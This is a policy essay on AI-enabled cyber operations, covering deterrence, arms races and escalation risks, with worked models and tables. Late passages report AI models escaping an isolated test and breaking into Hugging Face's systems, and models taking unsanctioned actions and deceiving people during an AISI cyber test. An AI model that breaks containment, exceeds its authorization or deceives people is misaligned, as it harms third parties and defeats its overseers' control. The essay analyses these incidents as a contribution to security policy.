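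Murphy and Stone made this prediction in 2025, and the evidence since then is mixed. Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches, and attributed the vast majority of intrusions to basic human and organisational failures. But Murphy and Stone expected AI to make those same failures easier to exploit, and the AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC described in autumn 2026 relied on familiar weaknesses.

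### Do defenders need to build attacking agents?

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that defenders cannot keep up unless they develop AI agents that attack. A scanner may list thousands of possible flaws, but an agent that tries to exploit them can show which ones an attacker could use and combine. That would help an organisation facing 300 patches decide which to install first.

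Such agents can spread, as the security-testing program Artex did. A leaked agent might help attackers more than it helps most defenders, because a small organisation may have nobody to run it or act on its findings.

Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to restrict expert-level agents to responsible researchers. They propose testing each version of an agent and limiting its use according to its abilities. They would run attacking agents only on isolated networks with full logging. Developers would then use these agents' findings to train other agents that can only detect and repair flaws, and would release only those.

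The case for attacking one's own systems is strong, and security teams have long paid people to do it. Slayton argues that the skills for attack and defence are so similar that a state can stay ready for offensive operations by practising on its own networks, without breaking into anyone else's.

The case for training new, specialised AI attackers has weakened. When Zhuo and colleagues wrote in February 2026, most attacking agents still followed workflows that people had designed. By November, a general-purpose model could take over AISI's hardest test network. A government with access to such a model can run it against a copy of its own systems instead of creating another set of dangerous weights that someone could steal.

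A state that cannot rely on access to foreign models has more reason to train its own attacking agent, probably from an open-weight model. It would then depend heavily on the isolated networks that Zhuo and colleagues recommend. Such isolation can fail. In summer 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment.

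## Do these programmes deter attacks?

There is little public evidence that AI hacking programmes discourage attacks, although officials and companies often defend them by arguing that they will. States and criminals have continued to spy on and steal from countries with strong cyber forces. Destructive attacks between major powers are rare, but they were rare before these programmes began.

### The case that officials and companies make

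Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360, compared the search for software flaws to nuclear deterrence when he presented his company's AI tools in June 2026. According to The Decoder, Zhou credited mutual deterrence with preventing nuclear war and said China needed an "equivalent strategic deterrent capability". Joseph Lin, chief executive of Twenty, an American start-up that builds offensive cyber weapons, argues that deterrence works only when adversaries face "credible consequences", according to The Next Web's *A startup that builds offensive cyber weapons just became a $1bn unicorn*.

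*President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) promises to "use all instruments of national power to raise the costs for their aggression". It also calls for AI tools that defend federal networks and "deter intrusions at scale". Britain's public case for Cyber Shield is mostly about defence.

These arguments rely on two different mechanisms. Deterrence by punishment means discouraging an attack by threatening to retaliate, and deterrence by denial means discouraging it by making it unlikely to succeed. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), the political scientist Joseph Nye defines deterrence as making someone believe that an action will cost them more than they gain. An attacker who reasons this way goes ahead when

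sB > c + rL

Here, s is the chance of success, B is the gain from success, c is the resources an attempt takes, r is the chance of punishment and L is the loss from punishment. Denial lowers s or raises c, while a threat of punishment raises r or L. All five are the attacker's own estimates, so a capability the attacker doesn't believe in won't deter them.

Suppose a spy agency values a set of stolen designs at $10 million, expects to succeed half the time and would spend $1 million on the attempt. To deter the attempt, the defender would have to cut the agency's chance of success to 10% or make it expect a punishment worth $4 million.

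### What a threat of punishment requires

A threat of punishment works only if the attacker believes four things: that the victim can identify it, that the victim can hurt it, that the victim would do so, and that it would lose something it values. If a spy agency considering an attack puts the first three at 70% each, and they are independent, the chance of punishment is 0.7³ ≈ 34%. A threatened loss of $10 million is then an expected loss of about $3.4 million, and the agency goes ahead if it expects to gain more than that.

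Identifying the attacker is difficult but often possible. Nye notes that a government can combine technical traces with other intelligence, and doesn't need proof that would satisfy a court. The attacker also can't be sure how much the victim knows. But early guesses can be wrong. Many people blamed Russia for the theft of 76 million addresses from JPMorgan Chase, until US prosecutors traced it to a criminal gang. Proving a correct accusation can also expose valuable intelligence sources. When the US government blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, many specialists doubted the claim until a leak suggested that American spies had been inside North Korean networks.

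AI could make attackers easier or harder to identify. The companies that run closed models can study an attacker's requests, but nobody can do this when the attacker runs an open-weight model. If many groups use the same public agents, investigators also learn less from the tools about who is behind an attack.

Attackers also have reason to doubt that a victim would retaliate. Gartzke and Lindsay argue in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2016) that American threats of a military response are not credible against minor attacks, which are the great majority, though they may discourage an attack that would cripple essential services. Retaliation is also risky for a country that depends heavily on computers. Nye cites Richard Clarke and Robert Knake's argument that this dependence should probably deter the United States from starting a large cyber conflict.

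A victim can retaliate by means other than hacking, such as sanctions, prosecutions or military force, and the United States has promised in its strategy not to confine its responses to cyberspace. These options make the threat of punishment more believable, but they weaken the case for AI hacking programmes, because a government can use them without a stock of exploits.

The American strategy also tries to show by example that the US is willing to use its cyber forces. It says US forces left adversaries "blind and uncomprehending" during the operation to capture Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. This is some evidence that Washington will use cyber forces against a much weaker state during a military operation, but less evidence of what it would do to China in peacetime.

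Outside experts disagree about how much the strategy adds. CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?* welcomes it as an overdue warning to adversaries but calls it "more a statement of goals than a strategy". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s Cyber Strategy Falls Short* doubts that Cyber Command has enough people to support a war and run more disruption campaigns at the same time.

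The last condition, that the attacker has something to lose, is weakest for North Korea. *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton* (2026), testimony to Congress by the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, cites estimates that North Korean hackers stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025 and over $6 billion in total. The FBI blames North Korea for the largest theft of 2025, which took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. The country is already under heavy sanctions and has few links to the world economy, so other governments have little left to take away.

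### Revealing a weapon can disarm it

The hardest condition to meet is that the attacker must believe the victim can do it serious harm. Suppose a state could stop a rival's trains because their control system uses the flawed image library from the earlier example. If the state describes the flaw, the rival can remove the threat by installing the one-line patch, but if it says only that it can stop the trains, the rival may think it is bluffing.

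A state that reveals a cyber weapon to deter an opponent also helps the opponent defend against it. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. The Soviet Union could parade its nuclear missiles through Moscow because seeing a missile did little to help anyone stop it. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but patches came out within weeks of its discovery. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that cyber operations are much better for winning a conflict than for warning an opponent.

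Other secret weapons raise the same difficulty. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes how the United States learned to track Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s and kept this secret. A spy ring told the Soviets, who took countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover part of the ability. Green and Long suggest that governments ask whether a capability is irreplaceable and how easily an opponent could counter it. *Conceal or Reveal?*, also by Green and Long, finds that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they may be able to duplicate it and when they doubt that the opponent can respond.

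A government can also show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective but apparently fed them false technical information. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter the aircraft. The boast about Venezuela similarly advertises an effect without revealing the method. But outsiders can't tell how much of the effect came from hacking, so a sceptical rival may discount the boast.

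In *Swaggering in Cyberspace*, Neuman and Poznansky (2016) propose that a state deliberately give up an exploit by privately showing a rival a flaw in the rival's own system and making a demand. The rival could patch that flaw but would have to wonder what other exploits the state held. Giving up a valuable exploit would also show that the state was serious. Neuman and Poznansky admit that the rival may misread the message and that revealing one flaw may expose others. They also admit that the threat would be strong enough only for minor disputes, since the United States, for example, would not give up Hawaii to avoid a blackout.

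### Does it help to be able to make more exploits?

AI makes this proposal more practical, because a state that can find new flaws quickly loses less when it reveals one. Suppose each exploit has an independent 20% chance of still working when the state needs it:

| Exploits held | Chance that at least one works | Chance after revealing one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 36% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 87% |

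A state with ten exploits can reveal one to prove its skill and lose very little. If its AI system keeps finding more, the state can replace what it reveals, which meets the first condition in *Conceal or Reveal?*. *Article Review 145*, a review of that article by Holmes (2020), distinguishes a capability, which is the ability to do something, from the equipment used to do it. A state could advertise its ability to find flaws while keeping every particular flaw secret. Some of this ability is already public through tests of AI models. Any government can see from AISI's results that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a well-secured test network.

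However, revealing one exploit may prompt the rival to search all its systems. If the search cut each of the nine remaining exploits' chance of working from 20% to 5%, the chance that at least one worked would fall to 37%. The rival could also disconnect its most important machines, or search its software with a similar model.

A supply of new flaws also doesn't give a state access to the systems its rival cares about most. Neuman and Poznansky note that the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid took months of planning and reconnaissance. AI can find a flaw in a common program in hours, but a government that wants to threaten a particular power station still has to get into its systems and learn how they work. If it gets in, it has to keep that access secret, so the original problem returns.

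An AI system that produces exploits probably helps more with general deterrence, which rests on a reputation for skill, than with making a specific threat in a crisis. Gartzke and Lindsay think the United States gained some of this reputation when Stuxnet was exposed and Edward Snowden leaked details of the NSA's work, although it had wanted to keep both operations secret. They wrote before AI could find flaws on a large scale, and a large supply of exploits makes such a reputation easier to maintain. But states have an incentive to use short-lived exploits early, which makes it hard to hold them back as a threat.

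### How good is the nuclear comparison?

Zhou's comparison fails mainly because nuclear weapons are far more destructive and far fewer states have them.

| | Nuclear weapons | AI systems that find and exploit flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Destructiveness | One missile can kill millions | Mostly theft and temporary disruption so far |
| Visibility | States can display them safely | States can show test results but must hide exploits |
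| Durability | They still work after an enemy learns of them | A patch can disable an exploit at any time |
| Holders | Nine states | Many states, companies and criminal groups |

The attack on Ukraine's grid cut power to about 225,000 customers for three to six hours. Gartzke and Lindsay judge that even attacks like this one and Stuxnet do much less harm than a small war. AI might let an attacker hit many power companies at once, but a threat of blackouts would still be much less frightening than a threat to destroy cities.

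AI systems are more visible and durable than single exploits, because a government can publish a model's test scores without making the model less effective. But open-weight models catch up with the leading AI systems within months, so any advantage is brief.

The number of groups able to carry out attacks is also growing. Washington's August programme allows approved companies to attack foreign criminals. Tucker (2026), in *As warfare becomes engineering, the era of the digital mercenary dawns*, calls it "privateering for the digital age", after the private ships that governments once licensed to attack their enemies. With more possible attackers, it is harder to know whom to punish for an attack.

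Accounts differ on what Zhou meant by calling Mythos a cyber-nuclear weapon. The Decoder reports that he meant the model's ability to find flaws and combine them into attacks. Red Hot Cyber's *China responds to the Anthropic Mythos* (2026) reports that he meant the restrictions on who could use it. If he meant the restrictions, his complaint is reasonable, because a country without such a model can't check its own software as well as its rivals can.

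A Chinese model as good as the American one still wouldn't produce nuclear-style deterrence, because the NSA could go on searching Chinese software for flaws while China searched American software. China would protect itself better by finding and patching its own flaws first, which is the purpose of the plan Zhou offered to Chinese suppliers. Nye thinks crime is a better comparison than nuclear war, because governments try to reduce crime without expecting to prevent all of it.

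### Deterrence by denial

Denial avoids several problems with punishment. A hospital can install a patch without knowing who is attacking it, and a government can announce that its networks are well defended without revealing a weapon. Nye adds that the ability to recover quickly discourages attacks, because a successful attacker gains less. He expects denial to work best against criminals and small states, since a major intelligence agency will get through most defences if it keeps trying.

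AI makes it harder to deter attackers by denial, because it makes failed attempts so cheap. From the formula above, with no fear of punishment, an attack stops being worthwhile when the chance of success falls below c ÷ B. Suppose a successful attack on a small company earns $20,000:

- expert labour at $5,000 per attempt: 5,000 ÷ 20,000 = 25%
- an AI agent at $168 per attempt: 168 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 0.8%

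At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost in AISI's test, defences that stop 95% of attacks would discourage the expert but not someone using the agent. They would still prevent most of the harm, so they are worth having even if they deter nobody.

Defenders can make a failed attack more damaging to the attacker by exposing the methods used. Nye notes that when a victim publishes an anonymous attacker's code, other organisations can patch the flaws it uses, and the attacker loses an expensive exploit. This punishes the attacker without identifying it. AI agents could speed this up by extracting the exploit from an intrusion and warning other organisations within minutes. Exposure would do little harm to an attacker who uses old flaws or leaked passwords, as many of the AI-assisted attackers of autumn 2026 did.

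To show that strong defences deter attackers, a government would need to estimate how many attacks were never attempted because of them. It could start with an experiment in which it randomly chooses 100 of 200 similar hospitals, gives them AI defences and announces which ones have them. Suppose attackers make 500 serious attempts on the other 100 hospitals in a year and succeed 20 times. If the protected hospitals also face 500 attempts but only four succeed, the defences work but have not deterred attackers. If the protected hospitals face only 200 attempts, attackers are avoiding them.

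The government would also have to check whether attacks on the unprotected hospitals had risen, since attackers may have moved there. It would need the same monitoring equipment at all 200 hospitals, because better defences detect more attempts. Announcing which hospitals lacked protection would put them in danger, so a safer version might test protection for less important services. The public accounts of Gold Eagle and Cyber Shield don't describe any measurement of this kind.

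### Other reasons for restraint

Nye describes two more ways to dissuade an attacker. One is entanglement, in which the two sides depend on each other, so an attack would also harm the attacker. In 2009 the Chinese military urged its government to sell some of its dollar holdings to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan. China's central bank warned that this would hurt China too, and the government sided with the bank. An attack that shut down the American power grid would similarly damage an economy that buys Chinese goods. Entanglement restrains China more than North Korea, and it does little to stop quiet theft, which leaves trade intact.

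Norms, or shared expectations about acceptable behaviour, can also deter attacks, because breaking them can damage a state's reputation. The United States has long complained about China stealing commercial secrets for its companies. In 2014 it indicted five Chinese military officers, and in 2015 it threatened sanctions. That September, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support such theft. Nye thinks that the threat of sanctions and the public embarrassment changed China's stated policy, and perhaps its behaviour too. If so, the United States influenced China by threatening its trade and reputation, without demonstrating any ability to hack.

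### Constant contact instead of threats

Persistent engagement, a theory that US Cyber Command adopted in 2018, is based on the view that deterrence doesn't work below the level of war. States are always in contact through connected networks, and an opponent who steals a little every day never does enough to provoke serious retaliation. A defender who waits and threatens therefore keeps suffering losses. Under the theory, cyber forces should instead constantly look for opponents, expose their tools and disrupt their operations, preferably before they reach American networks.

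In *Is Deterrence Possible in Cyberspace?* (2017), Richard Harknett, who helped develop the theory, debated that question with Nye. The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* takes a middle position, arguing that disruption also reinforces deterrence by making attacks more expensive. The 2026 American strategy also combines the two. According to RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?*, it tries to make up for the limits of deterrence by disrupting adversaries before they act. RUSI thinks the plan to involve private companies might work against criminals but not against states.

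AI could make this constant disruption much harder to sustain. Lori Reynolds, a retired lieutenant general who once led the US Marine Corps' cyber command, said in April 2026 that persistent engagement was designed for a small number of sophisticated opponents and was "insufficient by itself", Axios reported. Reynolds still wanted American forces to keep "sparring" far from home, but said they also had to learn to operate while damaged.

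Opponents who rebuild quickly are as much of a problem as numerous ones. Suppose Cyber Command disrupts a group every 90 days and the group needs 30 days to rebuild its tools and servers. The group is then out of action a third of the time. If AI cuts its rebuilding time to three days, that share falls to about 3%, and Cyber Command would have to strike every nine days to get the same effect. Doing this against dozens of groups would require many more people, unless AI did much of the work.

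Cyber Command plans to use AI for this. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that it asked for $138 million for AI in the 2027 budget, partly for tools that "find, characterize, and counter adversary activity at machine speed". But it expects this spending to fall to $47 million by 2030, when its opponents will probably have much better models than they do now.

### The record so far

Sutton told Congress that China was "undeterred" and that two Chinese state-sponsored groups, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, had persisted even after they were discovered. Sutton also argued that "a purely defensive posture is no longer sufficient", which supported the Pentagon's case for more offensive operations. Still, U.S. Cyber Command also reports daily contact with state-sponsored hackers, and the North Korean thefts grew while the United States had one of the world's strongest cyber forces.

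Continued spying doesn't prove that deterrence has failed altogether, because nobody knows how much worse the spying would have been without deterrence. Most powerful states also spy, and have never seriously threatened to punish all spying. Nye quotes the view of Jon Lindsay, who co-wrote *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, that "deterrence works where it is needed most, yet it usually fails everywhere else".

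Destructive attacks are much less common. Nye's list of serious public cases up to 2016 includes Stuxnet, the Ukrainian blackout and an attack, widely blamed on Iran, that destroyed about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. None was a destructive attack by one major power on another. Lindsay's view fits this pattern, but so do several other explanations. The researcher Erik Gartzke argues that a large cyberattack gains a state little unless it also uses military force, according to the political science site Good Authority. States may also hold back because they can't predict the damage, because they fear a conventional or nuclear response, or because they are saving their access for a war. Sutton describes Chinese groups preparing for possible conflict in this way, which would make their peacetime restraint part of the plan.

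Even when an attacker holds back after a direct warning, it can be hard to tell whether the warning worked. In 2016 President Obama reportedly warned President Putin about interfering in the American election, and his government sent another warning over a hotline eight days before the vote. Russian hacking seemed to slow, and the administration called this a success for deterrence. Critics replied that Russia had already achieved its main goals.

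A few more years without a destructive attack between major powers would be almost no evidence that the AI programmes deter attacks. If such attacks happen at random, once every 20 years on average, the chance of none in three years is about 86%. If the programmes halved that rate, the chance would be about 93%. Much better evidence would be records of the attackers' reasoning, such as the minutes of a meeting where officials cancelled an operation because they feared retaliation or expected it to fail. Governments rarely release such records until decades later.

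## Are states in a cyber arms race, and could it escalate?

The United States and China are competing to use AI in cyber operations, but public evidence does not show that each is building up quickly because of the other. Much of the growth in 2026 followed the release of new commercial models, and criminals gave governments another reason to build these capabilities. Cyber operations have seldom led to military force. AI weakens some of the reasons for this, mainly by making attacks quicker to prepare and increasing the number of operations that could go wrong.

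### A test for an arms race

In an arms race, two states build up their weapons unusually fast in response to each other. In *Conceptualising Cyber Arms Races*, Craig and Valeriano (2016) ask whether both states are rapidly building up their cyber capabilities and whether they are competing with each other. For ordinary weapons, researchers often call a build-up rapid if military spending or personnel grows by at least 8% a year for three years in a row. Outsiders can't count cyber weapons, which are code, so Craig and Valeriano mostly looked at budgets and staff numbers.

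Their clearest case is the United States and Iran. After the discovery of Stuxnet in 2010, Iran set up a Supreme Council of Cyberspace, and its cyber security budget rose from $3.4 million in 2013 to $19.8 million in 2015. US Cyber Command's budget rose from $124 million in 2010 to $447 million in 2014, while total American defence spending fell. In January 2013 an American general said Stuxnet had "generated a reaction" by Iran and called for more spending.

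The dates fit a race but don't prove one, and Craig and Valeriano accept that Washington may have been responding at least as much to Russia or China. Their other case, North and South Korea, is weaker because it relies on defectors' estimates of the number of North Korean hackers and on the number of South Korean web servers that use encryption. Banks and shops install such servers for ordinary business, so counting them is a poor way to measure how the South Korean government responded to the North.

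The Council on Foreign Relations suggests counting government announcements, such as those of new military cyber units and national strategies. AI makes these counts less useful, because a command that replaced 50 specialists with agents would appear to have shrunk. Budgets can also mislead, because better weapons do not always cost more, as Craig and Valeriano warn. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest test network for less than half of what its predecessor cost.

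### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, a state arms to protect itself, its rivals feel less safe and arm too, and everyone may end up less secure even though nobody wanted a war. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who gave the best-known account of the dilemma in 1978, thought it was worst when attacking was easier than defending and when states could not tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Systems that find software flaws are hard to classify as defensive or offensive, because a rival can see that a state has one but not whether the state fixes the flaws it finds or exploits them.

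Ben Buchanan, who studies cybersecurity and international politics, extended the argument to intrusions. A state can defend itself better if it breaks into a rival's networks and learns which attacks the rival is preparing. But a state that plans to attack also has to break in beforehand. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) reports that planners at US Cyber Command estimated in 2009–10 that the first 90% of the work was the same for reconnaissance, defence and attack.

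Suppose American operators use the flawed image library from the earlier example to get into a Chinese military server, and their only aim is to learn which tools China's hackers use. The Chinese defenders find a hidden program that could copy files or delete them, and they have to guess which the Americans intend. Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham describe in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) how a state might mistake spying for preparation for an attack and strike first. Analysts worry most about a state discovering, during a crisis, that a rival is inside the networks that control its nuclear weapons.

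Even if spying does not increase, a state that uses AI agents to search its own networks will probably find more intruders, including some who have been there for years.

### When both sides build, and when they don't

The table gives invented payoffs for two states, A and B, that can each either stockpile software flaws for attacks or hold back. Each cell shows A's payoff and then B's, and higher numbers are better.

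| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back. A does better by building in either case, and so does B. Both therefore build and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Fear alone can produce the same result. Suppose building while the other side holds back is worth only 2.5, because an arsenal costs money and the state has no wish to dominate its rival. A would now rather hold back, provided that B does too. If p is the chance that B holds back, A can expect

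holding back: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p

building: 2.5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 0.5p

Holding back is better only when a state is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will do the same, so a state that is 60% sure would still build. That level of confidence is hard to reach because the rival's stock of flaws is secret and no inspector can count it.

The incentives change if the states search only software that both use and report every flaw to the software's maker. In the next table, a search lowers the searching state's payoff by 1, and the resulting patches raise each state's payoff by 2.

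| | B does not search | B searches and shares |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not search** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **A searches and shares** | 1, 2 | 3, 3 |

Searching is again the best choice whatever the other side does, but now it makes the rival safer. If a search cost 3, each state would prefer to leave the work to the other, and the problem would be too little searching.

This version requires trust as well, because an agency could report 90 flaws and keep 10. It also doesn't cover software that only one side uses. If 360 repairs a Chinese operating system, American spies may lose access and look harder for another way in. But this competition does less harm than stockpiling. A 2019 Cato Institute paper recommends a similar approach for the United States, with more sharing of intelligence, more repair of known flaws and no pre-emptive strikes on great powers.

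### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

The American build-up is rapid, at least for now. Cyber Command requested $138 million for AI in 2027, about 28 times what its new AI project received in 2026, though the two figures may not cover the same work. But it expects this spending to fall by about two-thirds by 2030, and one jump followed by a decline would not meet the 8% rule.

China publishes no comparable budget. The police ministry took over the Tianfu Cup hacking contest in January 2026, but that was a change of organiser and doesn't show how much the Chinese state is spending. Nor does the fast-rising count of software flaws claimed by the company 360.

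There is better evidence that the two sides are competing. In June 2026, 360's founder presented the company's flaw-finding system as China's answer to Mythos and modelled its release on Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The Pentagon's cyber policy chief told Congress that China was "undeterred". Dotterrer and colleagues, at a US Army research institute, cite adversaries' use of AI as a reason for urgency and warn against giving up the advantages AI offers. A 2026 article in Just Security describes American policy as moving from AI as a security tool to autonomous agents for defence and "offensive disruption". It adds that others also see what such agents could do, and cites the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025.

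These statements show that people on each side use the other to justify their work, but not that either government would build less if the other stopped. On the public record, "arms race" is a reasonable term for the competition to have better tools, but nobody outside China can yet confirm a rapid build-up by its government. The term fits Britain less well, because the public case for Cyber Shield is about attackers in general and the British government is also worried about its dependence on foreign technology.

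### Other reasons to build

The timing of events in 2026 fits a reaction to new products at least as well as a reaction to a rival. Anthropic, an American company, announced Mythos Preview in April. Trump signed the executive order on AI and security on 2 June, three weeks before the Chinese company 360 launched its systems.

Companies also profit from alarm. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) suggests that AI developers, which need enormous sums to train models, mix product launches with frightening announcements about what the models can do, though it calls this part of its argument speculative. AISI's tests confirm that the leading models are very capable, so commercial motives explain the tone of the announcements better than they explain the abilities described. 360 has a similar interest in presenting its products as the Chinese answer to Mythos.

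Governments would want these systems even without a rival state, because North Korean thieves and criminal gangs also attack them. The August memorandum that lets American companies hack on the government's behalf is aimed at criminals. Military commands also want larger budgets, which are easier to get when Congress believes a race is under way. Craig and Valeriano acknowledge that political, economic and technological pressures inside a country can greatly affect its military spending.

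Several more years of data could help show whether rivalry or new technology drives American spending. If rivalry does, spending should rise after Chinese advances and level off when China falls behind. If new technology does, spending in both countries should rise after each major model release, whichever country the model came from.

### Why cyber operations have seldom led to military force

Borghard and Lonergan cite a survey of cyber incidents between 2000 and 2014, which found that rival states tended to respond only to minor incidents, usually with similar severity. They found two cases in which a state answered hacking with military force, neither against another state: an American drone campaign against Islamic State in 2015 and an Israeli air strike on Hamas hackers in 2019. Healey and Jervis (2020) add that Israel gave a warning before its strike, so the building was empty.

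Borghard and Lonergan give four reasons for this restraint:

- A state may have no suitable attack ready when a crisis begins, because getting into an important network takes a long time.
- The effects of an attack are uncertain and often limited.
- An attack can expose tools and access that the state wants to keep for spying.
- Hacking usually does too little damage to make a military response seem worthwhile.

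Cyber operations can take the place of military ones. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes, and US forces instead attacked an Iranian database used to plan attacks on oil tankers. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019) discusses this crisis as an example.

Public opinion may also restrain governments. In a survey experiment, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked roughly 1,000 Americans how their country should respond to an attack, comparing cyberattacks with physical attacks that had the same effects. People were less willing to retaliate for the cyberattacks, according to a summary in *Responding to Uncertainty*. *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought* (Marks, 2019) reports that many opposed even a digital response to a cyberattack as damaging as an air strike. Because the effects were the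 same, the difference must come from how people view hacking itself.

Another experiment gave 800 people a crisis to manage. About 52% chose to calm it, 30% chose mild diplomatic or economic pressure, and only 18% chose to escalate with cyber operations, according to The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018).

This restraint has limits. Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, varied several features of an attack at once and found that Americans support retaliation in kind, and support going further as damage and deaths increase. This is compatible with Kreps and Schneider's result, since people may be less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a bombing but still want to retaliate when a cyberattack kills people. Neither experiment shows what a president would do with incomplete information and a few hours to decide.

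The historical record also comes mostly from calmer times. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), Healey and Jervis argue that cyber operations can relieve pressure in those periods but make an acute crisis more dangerous. Leaders who conclude from the record that cyberattacks never escalate may order larger attacks than any it contains. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* imagines Russian commanders assuring President Putin that disruptive attacks on the West are an easy and safe way to send a signal.

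### Which of these restraints could AI remove?

AI is most likely to remove the delay in preparing an attack. GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-secured test network in a median of 15.4 hours, so a state with no attack ready at the start of a crisis might have one within days. This speed applies mainly to attacks on ordinary office networks. To damage a power station, attackers still have to learn how its equipment works, and some industrial networks have no internet connection. Easier break-ins would also weaken the third restraint, because a state that can quickly get back in has less reason to protect its existing access.

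A leader who can order a cyberattack may choose that over an air strike, so preparing cyberattacks faster isn't always more dangerous. But it leaves less time for diplomacy.

Human control is a restraint on escalation, but governments could choose to give it up. Suppose two countries each let an automatic system disable any server used to attack the country. Criminals hijack servers in one country and use them to attack the other. The victim's system disables the servers, the first country's system treats this as an attack and responds, and both governments find out afterwards. No public programme described so far includes automatic retaliation. Cyber Shield's planned countermeasures include blocking malicious domains, and Cyber Command's AI chief has promised to keep people involved.

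The limits on physical damage will probably last longest. Many industrial plants have mechanical safeguards that software cannot override, such as valves that release dangerous pressure. Data is easier to destroy. AI agents could break into hundreds of companies separately and then wipe all their computers on the same day. Each company would suffer no more than victims of such attacks do now, but there would be many more victims. If the victims included hospitals, people could die, and Leal and Musgrave's results suggest that the American public would then accept a harsher response.

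### Attacks that reach the wrong target

The best-known case of uncontrolled spread involved no AI. In June 2017 attackers hid a destructive program, later called NotPetya, in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It copied itself from machine to machine, made data unreadable and did billions of dollars of damage around the world. Western governments blamed the Russian military. No state responded with military force, which supports Borghard and Lonergan's argument. But the attack also hurt Russian companies, including the oil company Rosneft, even though Russia apparently launched it.

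Whether such a program dies out depends on R, the average number of further networks that each infected network infects. When R is below 1, an outbreak that starts in one network reaches an average of

1 ÷ (1 − R)

networks in total. That is two networks if R is 0.5 and ten if R is 0.9. When R is above 1, the outbreak can keep growing until it runs out of vulnerable networks. An AI agent that worked out a new way into each network could raise R. It could also check whose network it was in and stop, which NotPetya did not do, but only if it followed its instructions reliably.

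In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked a target nobody had chosen. The company was testing the hacking skills of several models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment it believed was isolated. While trying to complete the test, the models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Woodward and Rogoyski mention one previously unknown flaw that the models found on the way, while Just Security describes many such flaws.

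Much of the press wrote that the models had "gone rogue". Woodward and Rogoyski object that the models were pursuing the task OpenAI had given them, and that people were at fault for reducing the safeguards and not isolating the test properly. They are right about who was responsible, but a foreign government that found such an agent in its networks would still have to deal with the intrusion. Stratfor's *AI Agents Demonstrate Unsanctioned Deceptive Activity* (2026) reports that another developer's model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, took unsanctioned actions and tried to deceive real people during an AISI cyber test, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

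Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's help in investigating and repairing the breach. Companies on good terms can compare records to establish that an attack was an accident. But if an American intelligence agency's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's network, the agency would have to reveal a secret operation to prove the mistake, and Beijing might not believe the explanation.

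More operations mean more of these mistakes, even if agents are more careful than people. Suppose a state runs 50 operations a year by hand and 1% reach the wrong target. The chance of at least one mistake in a year is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

If using agents cuts the error rate from one in 100 operations to one in 1,000, but they run 5,000 operations a year, the state should expect five mistakes a year, and the chance of at least one is above 99%.

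Most such mistakes would only be embarrassing. The worst would be those on a military network connected to nuclear forces. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, Acton (2020) warns that a nuclear-armed state could mistake spying for an attack on its nuclear forces, and that malicious software could accidentally spread to nuclear systems.

### The forecast of highly autonomous agents

In May 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a report on "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents". These agents would attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight, with the skill of sophisticated criminals or possibly an intelligence agency. The institute suggests 2028–2030 as a reasonable guess for when they will become feasible. It bases this on what it calls a naive extrapolation of a trend in which AI's cyber capabilities double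 about every eight months.

The dates are plausible if judged only by how long a task AI can complete. In April 2026 Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. Three doublings by April 2028 would bring that to 160 hours, or a month of full-time work. Progress since April 2026 has been fast. Dotterrer and colleagues wrote earlier in 2026 that agents could not sustain long, multi-stage attacks, but GPT-6.2 Astra has since sustained them repeatedly on a test network.

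But the test network had no defenders, whereas an agent in a real operation lasting months has to stay hidden. Dotterrer and colleagues point out that no current benchmark measures how well an agent weighs the risk of exposure or decides when to reveal a tool. So agents could become capable of secret operations against a watchful state later than a forecast based on test scores suggests, even if they become capable of attacking poorly defended companies sooner.

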